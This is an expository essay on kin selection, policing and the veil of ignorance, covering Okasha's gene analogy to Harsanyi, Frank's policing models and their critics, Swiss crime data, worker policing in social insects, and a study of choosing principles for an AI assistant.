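The resemblance to Harsanyi's theorem is close because the two procedures always give the same figure. For example, suppose a list has three gametes that all carry a. Harsanyi's observer, who has an even chance of being either copy, values the list at ½ × 0 + ½ × 3, or 1.5. Under fair meiosis in an animal that leaves three gametes, each copy also has an expected value of 1.5. Okasha proves that both figures are N/2 for any list of N gametes.

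The biological version avoids Sen and Weymark's objection because fitness is a count of gene copies. One copy of A counts the same as one copy of a, and the square root of the count would no longer measure what selection acts on. Using the expected value also makes sense because, in a large population, the gene with the higher expected number of copies spreads, as long as chance affects each animal independently. This condition fails for risks such as bad weather, which hits many animals at once, but it holds for meiosis, where the draw in one animal is independent of the draw in another.

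Rawls's maximin rule works badly for genes. However many gametes an animal makes, the worst result for a gene copy is that none of them carries it, so maximin would rank a highly fertile animal no higher than a nearly sterile one. Okasha concludes that Harsanyi's principle is true of genes, even though Harsanyi's argument about people is full of difficulties. The result for genes does not support the argument about people, because the "utilitarian" gene copies maximize the number of gametes, which implies nothing about whether society should maximize average well-being.

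Okasha also points out that lotteries other than fair meiosis would work. A single coin toss could decide whether an animal puts A in all its gametes or a in all of them. Each copy would still get half the total on average. He says he does not know why a separate toss for each gamete evolved instead.

### Ridley's shuffled neighbors

The biologist Mark Ridley had already applied Rawls's veil to genetics in *Mendel's Demon* (2000), but mainly to a different kind of chance. Before gametes form, the two chromosomes of a pair exchange segments, a process called crossing over. A gene may therefore enter a gamete without the genes that were near it on the chromosome.

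Most known cases of meiotic drive need two genes that work together. In fruit flies, one gene makes a toxin that disables gametes lacking an antidote, and a particular variant of a second gene supplies the antidote. The two genes sit so close on the chromosome that they are usually inherited together, so the toxin mostly disables gametes without the pair. If crossing over separated them, the toxin would be as likely to disable gametes with the toxin gene as gametes without it.

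Okasha thinks that Ridley put the veil in the wrong place. Harsanyi's observer is uncertain about which member they will become, and it makes no difference whether they are also uncertain about what the other members are like. In genetics, the counterpart of the observer's uncertainty is the toss between A and a. Crossing over helps explain how meiosis stays fair, but equal chances explain why fairness unites the genes. Okasha grants that another of Ridley's examples is a closer match. Some genes could gain by killing the sister gamete that forms alongside their own, but crossing over makes it uncertain whether the sister also carries a copy of the killer gene.

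Okasha's criticism seems right as a reading of Rawls and Harsanyi. But an equal chance is worth little if a member can improve on it. Crossing over, Ridley's example, removes one way of doing so, a protection that the philosophers' veil does not provide.

### Ignorance and the inability to change one's odds

In meiosis, not knowing one's position usually goes together with being unable to change one's odds, so people can easily credit the ignorance with effects that come from the inability. In other cases, one occurs without the other.

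Suppose copy A's effects can depend on its being A and not a, but A can't bias the toss. If A adds two gametes to the animal's output, A and a each gain one expected copy. If A damages a in a way that costs the animal two gametes, A loses one expected copy. Being able to act on its position is therefore useless to A, which still does best by helping the animal. Similarly, herders who split their milk equally know who they are and how many cows they own, but still can't gain by adding more.

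The outcome would be different if a single toss early in the animal's life settled what all its gametes would carry, and if A's effects could depend on the result. If A lost, two extra gametes would both carry a. Selection would then no longer favor help from A (leaving aside help that reaches A through the animal's relatives), even though A still has no way to cheat. Equal chances at the start are therefore not enough if members can act on the result. Their expected shares must still be equal, and beyond their control, when they act. Meiosis meets this condition for most of an animal's life because the two copies separate late, when the animal makes its gametes.

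A veil of ignorance can make people unanimous about a rule without giving them a selfish reason to keep it once the veil lifts and they can compete. Suppose herders vote on a grazing rule the day before they draw lots for who will be whom. Behind the veil, they all vote for a limit of ten cows each. After the draw, each herder can gain by breaking the rule, and if nothing stops them, they overgraze.

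This is no objection to Rawls or Harsanyi, who were asking which rules are just. Behind the veil, the herders could also vote for an enforced limit on cows, which would be worth having as long as they lost less milk to enforcement than to overgrazing. The veil would help them agree on policing, but only the policing would remove the gain from adding cows.

### What people choose behind a veil

Unlike gene copies, people may choose partly out of a sense of fairness and may still feel bound by their choice afterwards. Experiments have tested both possibilities.

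Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran an early series of experiments with students. In the version that *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes, 34 groups of five considered four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, the average, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a cap on inequality. The participants knew that their chances of landing in the five income classes were 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 percent, and in practice rounds they received real money according to the principle they picked and the class they drew. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) summarize this line of work as supporting hybrids that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximization, a result that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi predicted.

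Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. One group first considered what they would want for themselves if they might be anyone affected by a dilemma, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. A comparison group judged it without doing this exercise. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley saves five others, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the push happens. The exercise made participants more likely to approve of the push.

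Reasoning behind the veil of ignorance also made participants more willing to take one hospital patient off oxygen to save nine others, and to favor autonomous vehicles that sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians. Karen Huang told Marketplace (2020) that in an experiment with a real $200 donation, participants more often gave the money to the Indian charity if they had imagined having a one-in-three chance of being an American it would help and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian it would help.

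To test whether any exercise with probabilities would have had the same effect, Huang and colleagues gave a comparison group the vehicle dilemma with the odds reversed, so that each participant had a nine-in-ten chance of being the lone passenger. These participants did as much arithmetic and imagining as the others but made fewer utilitarian choices afterwards. The researchers conclude that the impartial odds caused the effect.

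*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) reports that Rose Martin and colleagues disputed this, arguing that someone who is nine times as likely to be a pedestrian as the passenger has a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. That is true, but Harsanyi's argument is meant to work this way, because someone with an equal chance of being each person is more likely to be in the larger group. When Martin's group gave participants even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, utilitarian answers still became more common. Bruno and colleagues then added a third option, maximin, and tested 239 Italians behind one veil modeled on Rawls and another on Harsanyi. They found that the veil affected moral judgments, but that its effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned the facts.

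The footbridge result also needs some caution. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several did not hold more impartial views about matters such as giving to charity. The $200 donation is better evidence of impartiality because it involved real money and no killing.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

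In Huang's life-and-death dilemmas, somebody dies whatever the participant chooses, so the worst position is equally bad either way and maximin favors neither option. Weidinger and colleagues offered a choice on which Rawls and Harsanyi would disagree. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who misunderstood the task. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some much denser than others, alongside three bots presented as humans. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would gather as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the players who were worst off. Half chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

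| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic task | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, about 72 percent of those behind the veil would do so. The estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6), so the two larger studies are a better guide. The effect disappeared when the principles had neutral labels, although participants still saw charts of who would get what. Weidinger and colleagues take this to mean that people need a description in words to reason morally. It could also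 mean that participants took a phrase like "most disadvantaged" as a hint about which answer was decent.

Fear of ending up in a bad field does not seem to explain much about people's choices behind the veil. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when they explained their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in those choices, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But they gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons. And in the fourth study the veil made people favor the worst off even though they knew the others were bots, with no welfare to protect.

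A veil also does not necessarily bring people to the same view. The Swiss university UniDistance describes a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen in which some participants stated their moral views behind a veil. They behaved less selfishly but became more polarized, each moving toward their own ideal of fairness. Gene copies under fair meiosis cannot polarize in this way because they have only one standard of success.

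Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether participants would keep to their choice once the veil was lifted. After the harvest, they assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst off and had benefited, but would now do better under the other principle. Of these, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Others had chosen the largest harvest but would now gain from help for the worst off. Of these, 29 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 33 percent of those who had known their field.

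The veil thus seems to have had some lasting influence, although the comparison probably exaggerates it. People who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst off out of self-interest, and if so, they would switch when their interest changed. Even behind the veil, about a third switched. The participants also had no way to take trees from one another, and in the real-time version they could not enter each other's fields, so the experiment measured loyalty to a principle in a group where competition was already impossible.

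## When policing evolves and when it does not

Under Frank's condition, r < 1 − c, policing could evolve in groups of ten unrelated individuals even if it reduced a policer's success by almost nine tenths. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) argued in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* that policing may evolve less easily than this suggests. They relaxed three of Frank's assumptions, and each change made the outcome less favorable to policing.

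### Three ways to pay for policing

In Frank's model, a policer gives up a percentage of its success, so it loses very little when competition has already destroyed most of the group's output. El Mouden and colleagues changed the model so that this loss no longer shrinks with the group's output, and policing then evolved only at intermediate relatedness. Their version fits a herder who patrols the pasture at night, since patrolling is as tiring on bare ground as on good grass.

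A small change to Frank's equation is enough to produce the same pattern. If the cost comes off at the end, fitness is

w = [ā + (1 − ā)(z / z̄)] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄] − ca

In a population with competitiveness at 1 − r and no policing, everyone has a fitness of r, and a rare policer has r + ra(1 − r) − ca. Policing spreads when

c < r(1 − r)

The right-hand side peaks at 0.25, when r is 0.5. When r is low, a policer supplies too little of its group's policing to make much difference. When r is high, there is too little competition to repress. With a cost of 0.2, policing spreads only if r is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

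Policing evolves more easily than in Frank's model if a policer gives up only part of its ability to compete. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, modeled molecules that copy themselves inside an early cell. A molecule can use a catalyst to make extra copies of itself at the others' expense, or it can police by occupying the catalyst without copying anything, so that the others can't use it. A policer gives up a fraction c of its ability to compete. Because its relatives also police and compete less, its share shrinks in proportion to c(1 − r), where r is relatedness, while its group's output grows in proportion to 1 − r. Relatedness cancels out, so policing spreads whenever c is below 1, unless r is exactly 1, when there is nothing to police.

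The table gives the cost below which slight policing can spread under each assumption.

| Relatedness (r) | Policer loses a percentage of its success (Frank) | Policer loses a fixed amount | Policer loses some ability to compete (Ågren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 |

The cost means something slightly different in each column, so the useful comparison is between the columns' trends. As relatedness increases, one column falls steadily, one rises and then falls, and one stays the same. Whether strangers are more likely than relatives to evolve policing therefore depends on what a policer gives up, which biologists would have to measure for each species.

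### Damage that policing cannot undo

In Frank's model, full policing restores the group's entire output, no matter how hard the members still try to compete. Real policing often comes too late to restore everything. For example, a herder who drives a neighbor's extra cows off the common can't put back the grass they have eaten.

El Mouden and colleagues found that full policing cannot evolve if it recovers only part of the loss from competition, because policing remains worthwhile only if some competition gets through. Under full policing, a competitor would gain nothing and would still do some damage to the group, including itself and its relatives. Selection would then reduce competitiveness until there was nothing left to police, and members who put no resources into policing would do better.

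If full policing undid half of the damage and Frank's equation otherwise stayed the same, ten strangers with a policing cost of 0.2 would settle at a policing level of about 0.71 and a fitness of about 0.21. That is about twice their fitness without policing, but far below the 0.8 that Frank's original equation predicts.

### Where the extra offspring go

Policing spreads in Frank's model because a well-policed group has more offspring, and these compete with the offspring of the whole population. If the young stay close to home, they mostly compete with their own relatives, so the group gains much less from producing more of them. El Mouden and colleagues studied this with an "open" model, in which the modeler sets relatedness directly, and a "closed" model of many small islands, in which relatedness depends on the size of the groups and how many of the young leave. They found that large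 groups and competition between relatives both make policing less likely to evolve. Frank's condition instead implies that larger groups favor policing, because relatedness (r) is lower in a larger group of strangers.

El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing persists more readily than it invades. The equation with a fixed cost shows one way this can happen. Ten strangers can't start policing unless the cost is below 0.09. If they already police fully, their latent competitiveness has no effect, and in this version it rises to (1 − r)/r, which is 9 for the ten strangers. If one of them then stops policing, a tenth of that competition is no longer suppressed, and output falls from 1 to 0.1. That member saves the cost of policing but loses 0.9, so policing persists at any cost below 0.9.

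A population could therefore evolve policing while its groups consisted of close relatives and keep it after unrelated individuals joined them. If so, policing in a group of unrelated individuals today is poor evidence that it could have evolved in such a group.

### Mutations in the wrong order

History also matters in Brandvain and Wade's genetic model, where populations can settle into stable mixtures of police and civilians and may take a very long time to reach Frank's equilibrium. This happens partly because each trait determines which mutations in the other can spread. When competitiveness is fixed at 0.7 and policing has a cost of 0.4, their formulas give policing levels of about 0.55 among full siblings and 0.16 among half siblings. A mutation for stronger policing would disappear from either population, even if competition later became fierce enough for the same mutation to spread.

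A population can move toward or away from Frank's equilibrium, depending on which mutations happen to arise first. Brandvain and Wade expect species, and even populations of the same species, to differ in how much they compete and police. They also found that selection does not link the two traits, so the most competitive individuals are as likely as any others to police.

### Peace without police

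Cant (2012), in *Suppression of Social Conflict and Evolutionary Transitions to Cooperation*, also questioned Frank's assumption that a member's share depends on the ratio of its competitive effort to the group's average. Under this assumption, if two unrelated members make no effort, either can take everything by making the slightest effort, so peace never lasts.

Cant based shares on the difference between efforts instead. If two equally strong members make efforts x and y, the first one's share is

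1 / (1 + e^(d(y − x)))

where d measures how decisive a difference in effort is. Output is 1 − x − y. At peace, each member gets 0.5. Suppose one of them then makes an effort of 0.1. If d is 1, its share rises only to 52.5 percent while output falls to 0.9, so it ends up with 0.47. If d is 4, its share is about 60 percent and it gets 0.54. Peace between unrelated members is stable when d is below 2, and between full siblings when d is below 6. If one member is weaker, there is also a range in which only the stronger one competes.

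Which version applies depends on the kind of competition. When two females lay eggs in one nest and the chicks scramble for food, a mother's success depends on what proportion of the chicks are hers, so the ratio fits well. When the females kill each other's young, a female that kills none may still raise some of her own, because her rival can't always tell which young are whose. A group of unrelated individuals may therefore be peaceful without policing.

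### Enforcement from genomes to symbioses

Ågren and colleagues accept that such details matter, but they argue that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life. They define enforcement as an action that evolves, at least in part, to reduce selfish behavior within a cooperative alliance. The selfishness that an individual experiences from its n partners is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

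where z is a partner's selfishness and β is how much that partner matters to the individual. Suppose a herder deals equally with two neighbors whose selfishness is 0.2 and 0.8, so that y is 0.5. The herder can do nine tenths of their business with the better neighbor, which lowers y to 0.26. This is partner choice. Or the herder can get the worse neighbor to behave half as selfishly, which lowers y to 0.3. This is partner manipulation, and Frank's policing belongs here.

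Much of the evidence comes from cases where enforcement is missing or new. The P element is a piece of DNA that copies itself around the fruit fly genome and can harm the flies' offspring. American flies evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control over similar elements, which now make up more DNA than the whole genome of some related species. In a butterfly called the great eggfly, bacteria that kill male eggs can reduce males to a few percent of the population. A butterfly gene that protects males can spread within a few generations.

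Enforcement can limit selfishness even without shared inheritance, as it does in the bobtail squid. Each generation of squid acquires its luminous bacteria anew and uses their light to hunt and hide. The squid has several ways to exclude or harm bacteria that don't produce light, and these appear to eliminate almost all selfishness.

Ågren and colleagues also built six models covering five levels of life, from genomes to partnerships between species. One concerns early complex cells that reproduced by fusing in pairs, each bringing its own internal bacteria, like the ancestors of mitochondria. Bacteria that kill the other cell's bacteria double their own transmission, so killing spreads if it reduces the fused cell's fitness by less than half. Once nearly all the bacteria are killers, the two sets destroy each other, leaving the fused cell with almost no fitness. A gene in the nucleus that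 eliminates one set beforehand can then spread easily, because the cell is better off even if the gene does it some harm. This may be one reason why offspring usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent.

In the model of self-copying molecules, policing never evolves if it evens out the molecules' shares without improving the cell's output. Molecules in the same cell still compete, but sharing a cell gives them a common output that policing can protect.

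Selfishness evolved in all six models when there was no enforcement. Enforcement evolved at every level modeled over a wide range of conditions, although it could fail to evolve if it reduced the enforcer's fitness too much. Ågren and colleagues suggest that this loss of fitness might be small because a lineage may try many forms of enforcement until one arises that takes little from the enforcer, and because a powerful individual, such as a host, can often enforce with little loss.

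The survey can include only systems in which somebody has looked for enforcement, a bias it acknowledges. It adds that the most effective enforcement is the hardest to see because so little selfishness remains to be observed. That is plausible, but it means that a lack of visible enforcement hardly counts against the survey's thesis. Crosses between populations are more informative because they can put a selfish gene into offspring that lack its suppressor.

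### The dispute over the word "enforcement"

Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, agreed that enforcement is central but objected to the definition. They argued that enforcement, in everyday language, involves "manipulation by force" that benefits the actor at the receiver's expense. They also considered it essential to distinguish cooperation caused by harm from cooperation caused by help or incentives.

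In their reply, Ågren and colleagues pointed out that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites. They also argued that help and harm can have the same effect. An animal can increase its useful gut bacteria by feeding them or by poisoning other bacteria, and selection on the useful bacteria may be the same either way.

Ågren and colleagues make the stronger argument about predators, and their definition is precise, but it covers much more than repression of competition. Frank's policing makes shares more equal, whereas a host that feeds only its most useful bacteria makes them less equal. The bacteria still compete, but to be chosen by the host, and being useful helps them only to the extent that the host can tell which ones are useful. The survey therefore supports the claim that something usually limits selfishness, but much of it is not evidence for the equalizing of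 shares in Frank's model.

### Police budgets and crime in Switzerland

Switzerland's 26 cantons run their own police forces under one federal criminal code, which makes them easy to compare. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli, 2011) uses police spending per head to measure policing, and registered crimes per head, excluding drug and traffic offenses, to measure selfishness. In place of relatedness, it uses an index of similarity, which is higher in cantons with fewer inhabitants and a smaller proportion of foreigners.

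Crime and police spending vary widely between cantons. In 2009, Geneva registered 141 crimes per 1,000 inhabitants and Appenzell Innerrhoden 27. The year before, Geneva spent about 794 francs per head on police and Appenzell Innerrhoden about 242. Kümmerli expected all of the following correlations to be negative.

| Correlation across cantons | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and crime, controlling for policing | −0.56 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
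| Similarity and policing | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Policing and crime | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Cantons with more policing had more crime. Governments spend more on police where there is more crime, so Kümmerli compared changes in police spending and crime between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that increased police spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 inhabitants. In the six that reduced it, crime rose by 1.8, but the margin of error was larger than the rise. The correlation between the two changes was −0.44, which is only just statistically significant.

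Kümmerli reads these results as full support for the theory but warns that correlations can't establish causes. The similarity index is the weakest part of the evidence. Cantons with many inhabitants and many foreigners tend to be urban, and cities may have more crime for other reasons, such as commuters and visitors. The comparison also doesn't show who commits the crimes. Kümmerli suggests that even if similarity reduces crime, people in small communities may behave better because they expect to meet again and care about their reputations, which would be reciprocity rather than kin selection.

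Low similarity and high police spending would also be linked if governments were simply responding to crime, even if policing had not evolved as Frank describes. Kümmerli proposes a stronger test, a laboratory experiment that varies how similar the participants are and measures how much they cooperate and police.

### Which of Frank's predictions survive

Frank predicted that, without policing, competition increases as relatedness falls. This prediction has the best support, both from Brandvain and Wade's model and from fig wasps. Cant's model adds an exception for groups whose members gain little by competing. Selection can favor policers even when they do worse than their neighbors.

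The prediction that low relatedness favors policing does not always hold, because it depends on how policing reduces the policers' own fitness. Once policing starts, it rises to its maximum only if it can undo all the damage from competition. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) reports that the precise conditions under which policing evolves are still unclear, even for ants, bees and wasps, whose workers police one another by eating one another's eggs.

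## Does policing produce cooperation or only suppress selfishness?

Suppose the ten herders post guards at the gate of the common to let in no more than ten cows per herder. The herders might keep buying extra cows and trying to slip them past the guards. They might stop buying cows they can't graze. Or they might stop buying them and spend the money and time they save on digging ditches. Counting the cows on the pasture would not distinguish these cases, but policing has made the herders more helpful only in the last.

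Policing can therefore block selfish acts without removing the disposition to commit them, weaken that disposition, or redirect effort from competition into work for the group. The argument that members who cannot compete can gain only through the group implies that they will redirect their effort, but most of the evidence is about the other two effects.

### Competitiveness behind the guards

Frank's model allows blocking without any change of heart. If policing is held at a level a in his 1996 equation, competitiveness settles at

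z* = (1 − r) / [(1 − r)(1 − a) + r(1 − ca)]

With no policing this is 1 − r, as before. As policing becomes complete, it rises toward the limit that Frank gives,

z* → (1 − r) / [r(1 − c)]

For ten strangers (r = 0.1) with a policing cost c of 0.2, the limit is 0.9/0.08, or 11.25, which is more than twelve times their competitiveness without policing.

Competitiveness rises because policing reduces a member's gain from competing and the resulting damage to its own group by the same factor, 1 − a. These two reductions cancel out, but the group also produces more, which makes a larger share of its output worth more. In this version, competing harder has no other downside for the member.

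The table shows the result for the ten strangers at several fixed levels of policing. The last column uses Frank's later equation, with d, the private loss from competing, set to 0.1.

| Policing (a) | Latent competitiveness, competing is free | Competition that gets through | Output per head | Latent competitiveness, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.44 |
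| 0.9 | 5.23 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Approaching 1 | 11.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When members lose nothing by competing, policing half of all interactions achieves very little, because they nearly double their efforts to compete. Frank suggests treating the policed part of their competitiveness as effort spent avoiding the police. He compares such a group to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes them explode at the surface.

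A cost of competing can reverse the trend. Frank describes two opposing forces. Policing absorbs part of each member's competitive effort, which favors more of it, but it also makes the effort less rewarding while the member still pays for all of it. In the last column, competitiveness first rises and then falls almost to zero. (With d at zero, the later equation has a limit of 9 instead of 11.25, so the difference between the columns is nearly all due to the cost.)

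So whether the herders stop buying cows depends on whether the cows cost them anything. Neither version of the model predicts whether they will dig ditches, because members have no trait that could raise output per head above 1, its value when no competition gets through. A member that competes less when d is positive has more vigor left, but in the equation that vigor raises only its own fitness. Frank's model shows how a group can stop destroying its output, but predicting additional help would require adding helping as a separate trait.

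### Why honeybee workers eat one another's eggs

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs. Biologists call this worker policing, and it is probably the best-studied example of policing in animals.

The usual explanation starts from how closely a worker is related to the different males her colony could raise. Relatedness here means the chance that a worker carries, by descent, a copy of a gene found in the male.

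- All of her own son's genes come from her, so the figure is 1.
- The queen's son gets all his genes from the queen, and the worker has a one-half chance of having inherited the same copy of any of them, so the figure is 1/2.
- Another worker's son gets all his genes from that worker. The figure is 3/4 if the two workers have the same father and 1/4 if they do not, which averages 1/4 + 1/(2n) when the queen has mated equally with n males.

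If the queen mates with one male, a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons (3/4) than to the queen's (1/2). With two mates the two values are equal, and with ten, which is typical of honeybees, they are 0.3 and 0.5. In that last case, selection favors a worker who eats another worker's egg if a son of the queen grows up in its place. It also favors a worker who lays eggs of her own, so the same bee can gain by doing both.

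Each worker's son may displace less than one son of the queen. If the number displaced is α and the queen has n mates, workers gain by policing when α/2 is greater than 1/4 + 1/(2n). At an α of 0.6, the queen would need more than ten mates for this to hold.

Policing can benefit the police without making the colony more productive. Suppose a colony raises 1,000 males, 100 of them workers' sons, and policing replaces those 100 with sons of the queen. The colony still raises 1,000 males, but reproduction has shifted from workers to the queen, and the police are better off because they are more closely related to her sons than to the workers' sons. In Frank's pasture model, by contrast, policing spreads only because it protects the group's output.

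Worker policing also does not equalize members' prospects, since it leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that coercion usually increases inequality in insect colonies but often promotes fairness in human societies and in partnerships between species.

The relatedness explanation is well supported but incomplete. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe a comparison of 90 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 percent of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 percent in species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. But worker policing also occurs in species whose queens mate once, such as the European hornet, so it must have other benefits there. It may let workers raise a larger proportion of females, or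 improve the colony's productivity.

### When laying eggs stops being worthwhile

Eating workers' eggs can make laying them pointless, so over generations workers can evolve to lay fewer, even though it doesn't stop an individual worker from laying more. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call this restraint "acquiescence" and work out when selection should favor it.

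In their model, a worker who lays eggs does no other work. In a colony of n workers, she reduces the colony's reproduction by 1/n. In return, she replaces a fraction S/q of the queen's male eggs with her own, where S is the survival of a worker's egg relative to a queen's egg, and q is how many male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. If no other worker lays, and R is the relatedness among sister workers, laying pays only when

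S > (1 + 4R) × q/n

For honeybees, Wenseleers and colleagues use 35,000 workers, a q of 25 and an R of 0.3, which gives a threshold of about 0.0016. Policing must therefore kill more than 99.8 percent of workers' eggs before every worker does best by not laying. In the European hornet, whose colonies have about 400 workers, killing 97.7 percent is enough.

The model predicts that without policing, about 56 percent of honeybee workers, 33 percent of common wasp workers and 19 percent of hornet workers would lay eggs. The paper cites actual proportions below 2 percent for all three species. Wenseleers and colleagues conclude that kinship alone can't explain this restraint and that it must have evolved in response to policing.

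The model fits honeybees less well than this suggests. Workers lay about 7 percent of the male eggs, but only about 0.1 percent of adult males are workers' sons, so policing kills about 99 percent of workers' eggs. At that level of policing, the model's full formula still predicts that nearly half of all workers will lay, because a colony of 35,000 loses so little when one of them stops working. In reality, fewer than one in a thousand has active ovaries, so something else is probably keeping workers from laying. One possibility is aggression. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) reports that honeybee workers attack laying workers, but nobody knows how much this reduces laying.

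Some workers have also evolved ways to evade policing. Certain honeybee workers lay eggs that escape it, perhaps by imitating the chemical signature of the queen's eggs. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and no longer police. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that eats their eggs. In these cases, policing has redirected effort into evasion, much as in Frank's model when individuals lose nothing by competing.

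### Enforced altruism in ten species

If policing leads workers to give up laying eggs, fewer workers should lay in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* with nine species of wasps and the honeybee, the only ten species with the necessary data.

Researchers measured policing as the reduction in the survival of workers' eggs relative to queens' eggs. For some species, they used experiments that followed both kinds of egg, usually for about a day. For others, they compared the proportion of workers' sons among male eggs with the proportion among older males. For four species they could use both methods, and the results agreed closely. To find out how many workers were reproducing, researchers dissected workers and counted those whose largest developing egg was at least half the size of a mature one.

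| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% |

Across all ten species, the correlation between policing effectiveness and the proportion of reproductive workers was −0.94, and the relationship held after Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for the species' shared ancestry. It doesn't depend on the paper wasp, which is an outlier. Among the other nine species, fewer than 3 percent of workers reproduced in each of the four where policing was at least 98 percent effective, and more than 5 percent did in each of the five where it was less effective.

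In colonies with a queen, closer relatedness went with more egg-laying by workers (a correlation of 0.82). This fits the theory that low relatedness favors worker policing. If kinship were what kept workers from laying, closer relatedness would go with less laying. It did in colonies without a queen, where policing stops (a correlation of −0.79), as kin selection predicts.

Ten species is a small sample, and causation could partly run the other way, because police may catch a larger share of workers' eggs where few workers lay any. The comparison with queenless colonies supports an effect of policing in most of the species, but not all. Among Norwegian wasps, about 8 percent of workers had active ovaries whether or not there was a queen, even though policing in colonies with a queen was 94 percent effective.

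The study is still better evidence than a count of surviving sons would be, because inactive ovaries show that a worker isn't trying to reproduce, rather than trying and failing. But Wenseleers and Ratnieks measured altruism as the proportion of workers without active ovaries, and did not measure how much those workers helped. A worker who neither lays eggs nor forages would count as an altruist. The correlation therefore shows that fewer workers lay eggs, but doesn't by itself show that they help more.

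### Do workers who stop laying work harder?

In 2003, Frank wrote that such a shift of effort toward the colony "has not been shown empirically". He thought it was possible, and described Andrew Bourke's scenario, in which the shift would reinforce itself. Policing works better in larger colonies, where no single worker can dominate the rest. Workers there would have less reason to keep the ability to reproduce and would become more specialized for work, making the colony more efficient and therefore even larger.

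There is indirect evidence that laying eggs and working compete for a worker's time. Wenseleers and colleagues cite a study of the prairie yellowjacket, a wasp, in which laying workers in queenless nests were never seen foraging and only rarely fed larvae. In one ant species, contests for dominance among workers reduced their time on brood care by 15 percent. Queenless colonies of three wasp species produced 50 to 75 percent as much as colonies of the same size with a queen.

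These findings make redirected effort plausible, but the queenless colonies had lost their queen as well as their policing, and losing the queen could itself lower output. The workers who lay may also be ones who would have done little work anyway. The models of acquiescence assume that a worker who refrains from laying goes back to work, so they can't show that she does.

Some of the best evidence for redirected effort concerns a different decision, whether a female larva becomes a queen or a worker. A larva usually has more to gain as a queen, but a colony needs very few queens. Adult honeybee workers give most female larvae too little food to become queens, and only about 0.01 percent do. Here, preventing the selfish outcome does supply the colony with labor, because the remaining larvae develop into workers.

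In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in identical closed cells with similar amounts of food, so adults can't control what a larva becomes. Between 5 and 14 percent of larvae become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year. Workers kill the extra queens, which stops them from reproducing but comes too late to turn them into workers. The killing also doesn't deter larvae from becoming queens, since all queens are the same size and a larva has no safer way to become one.

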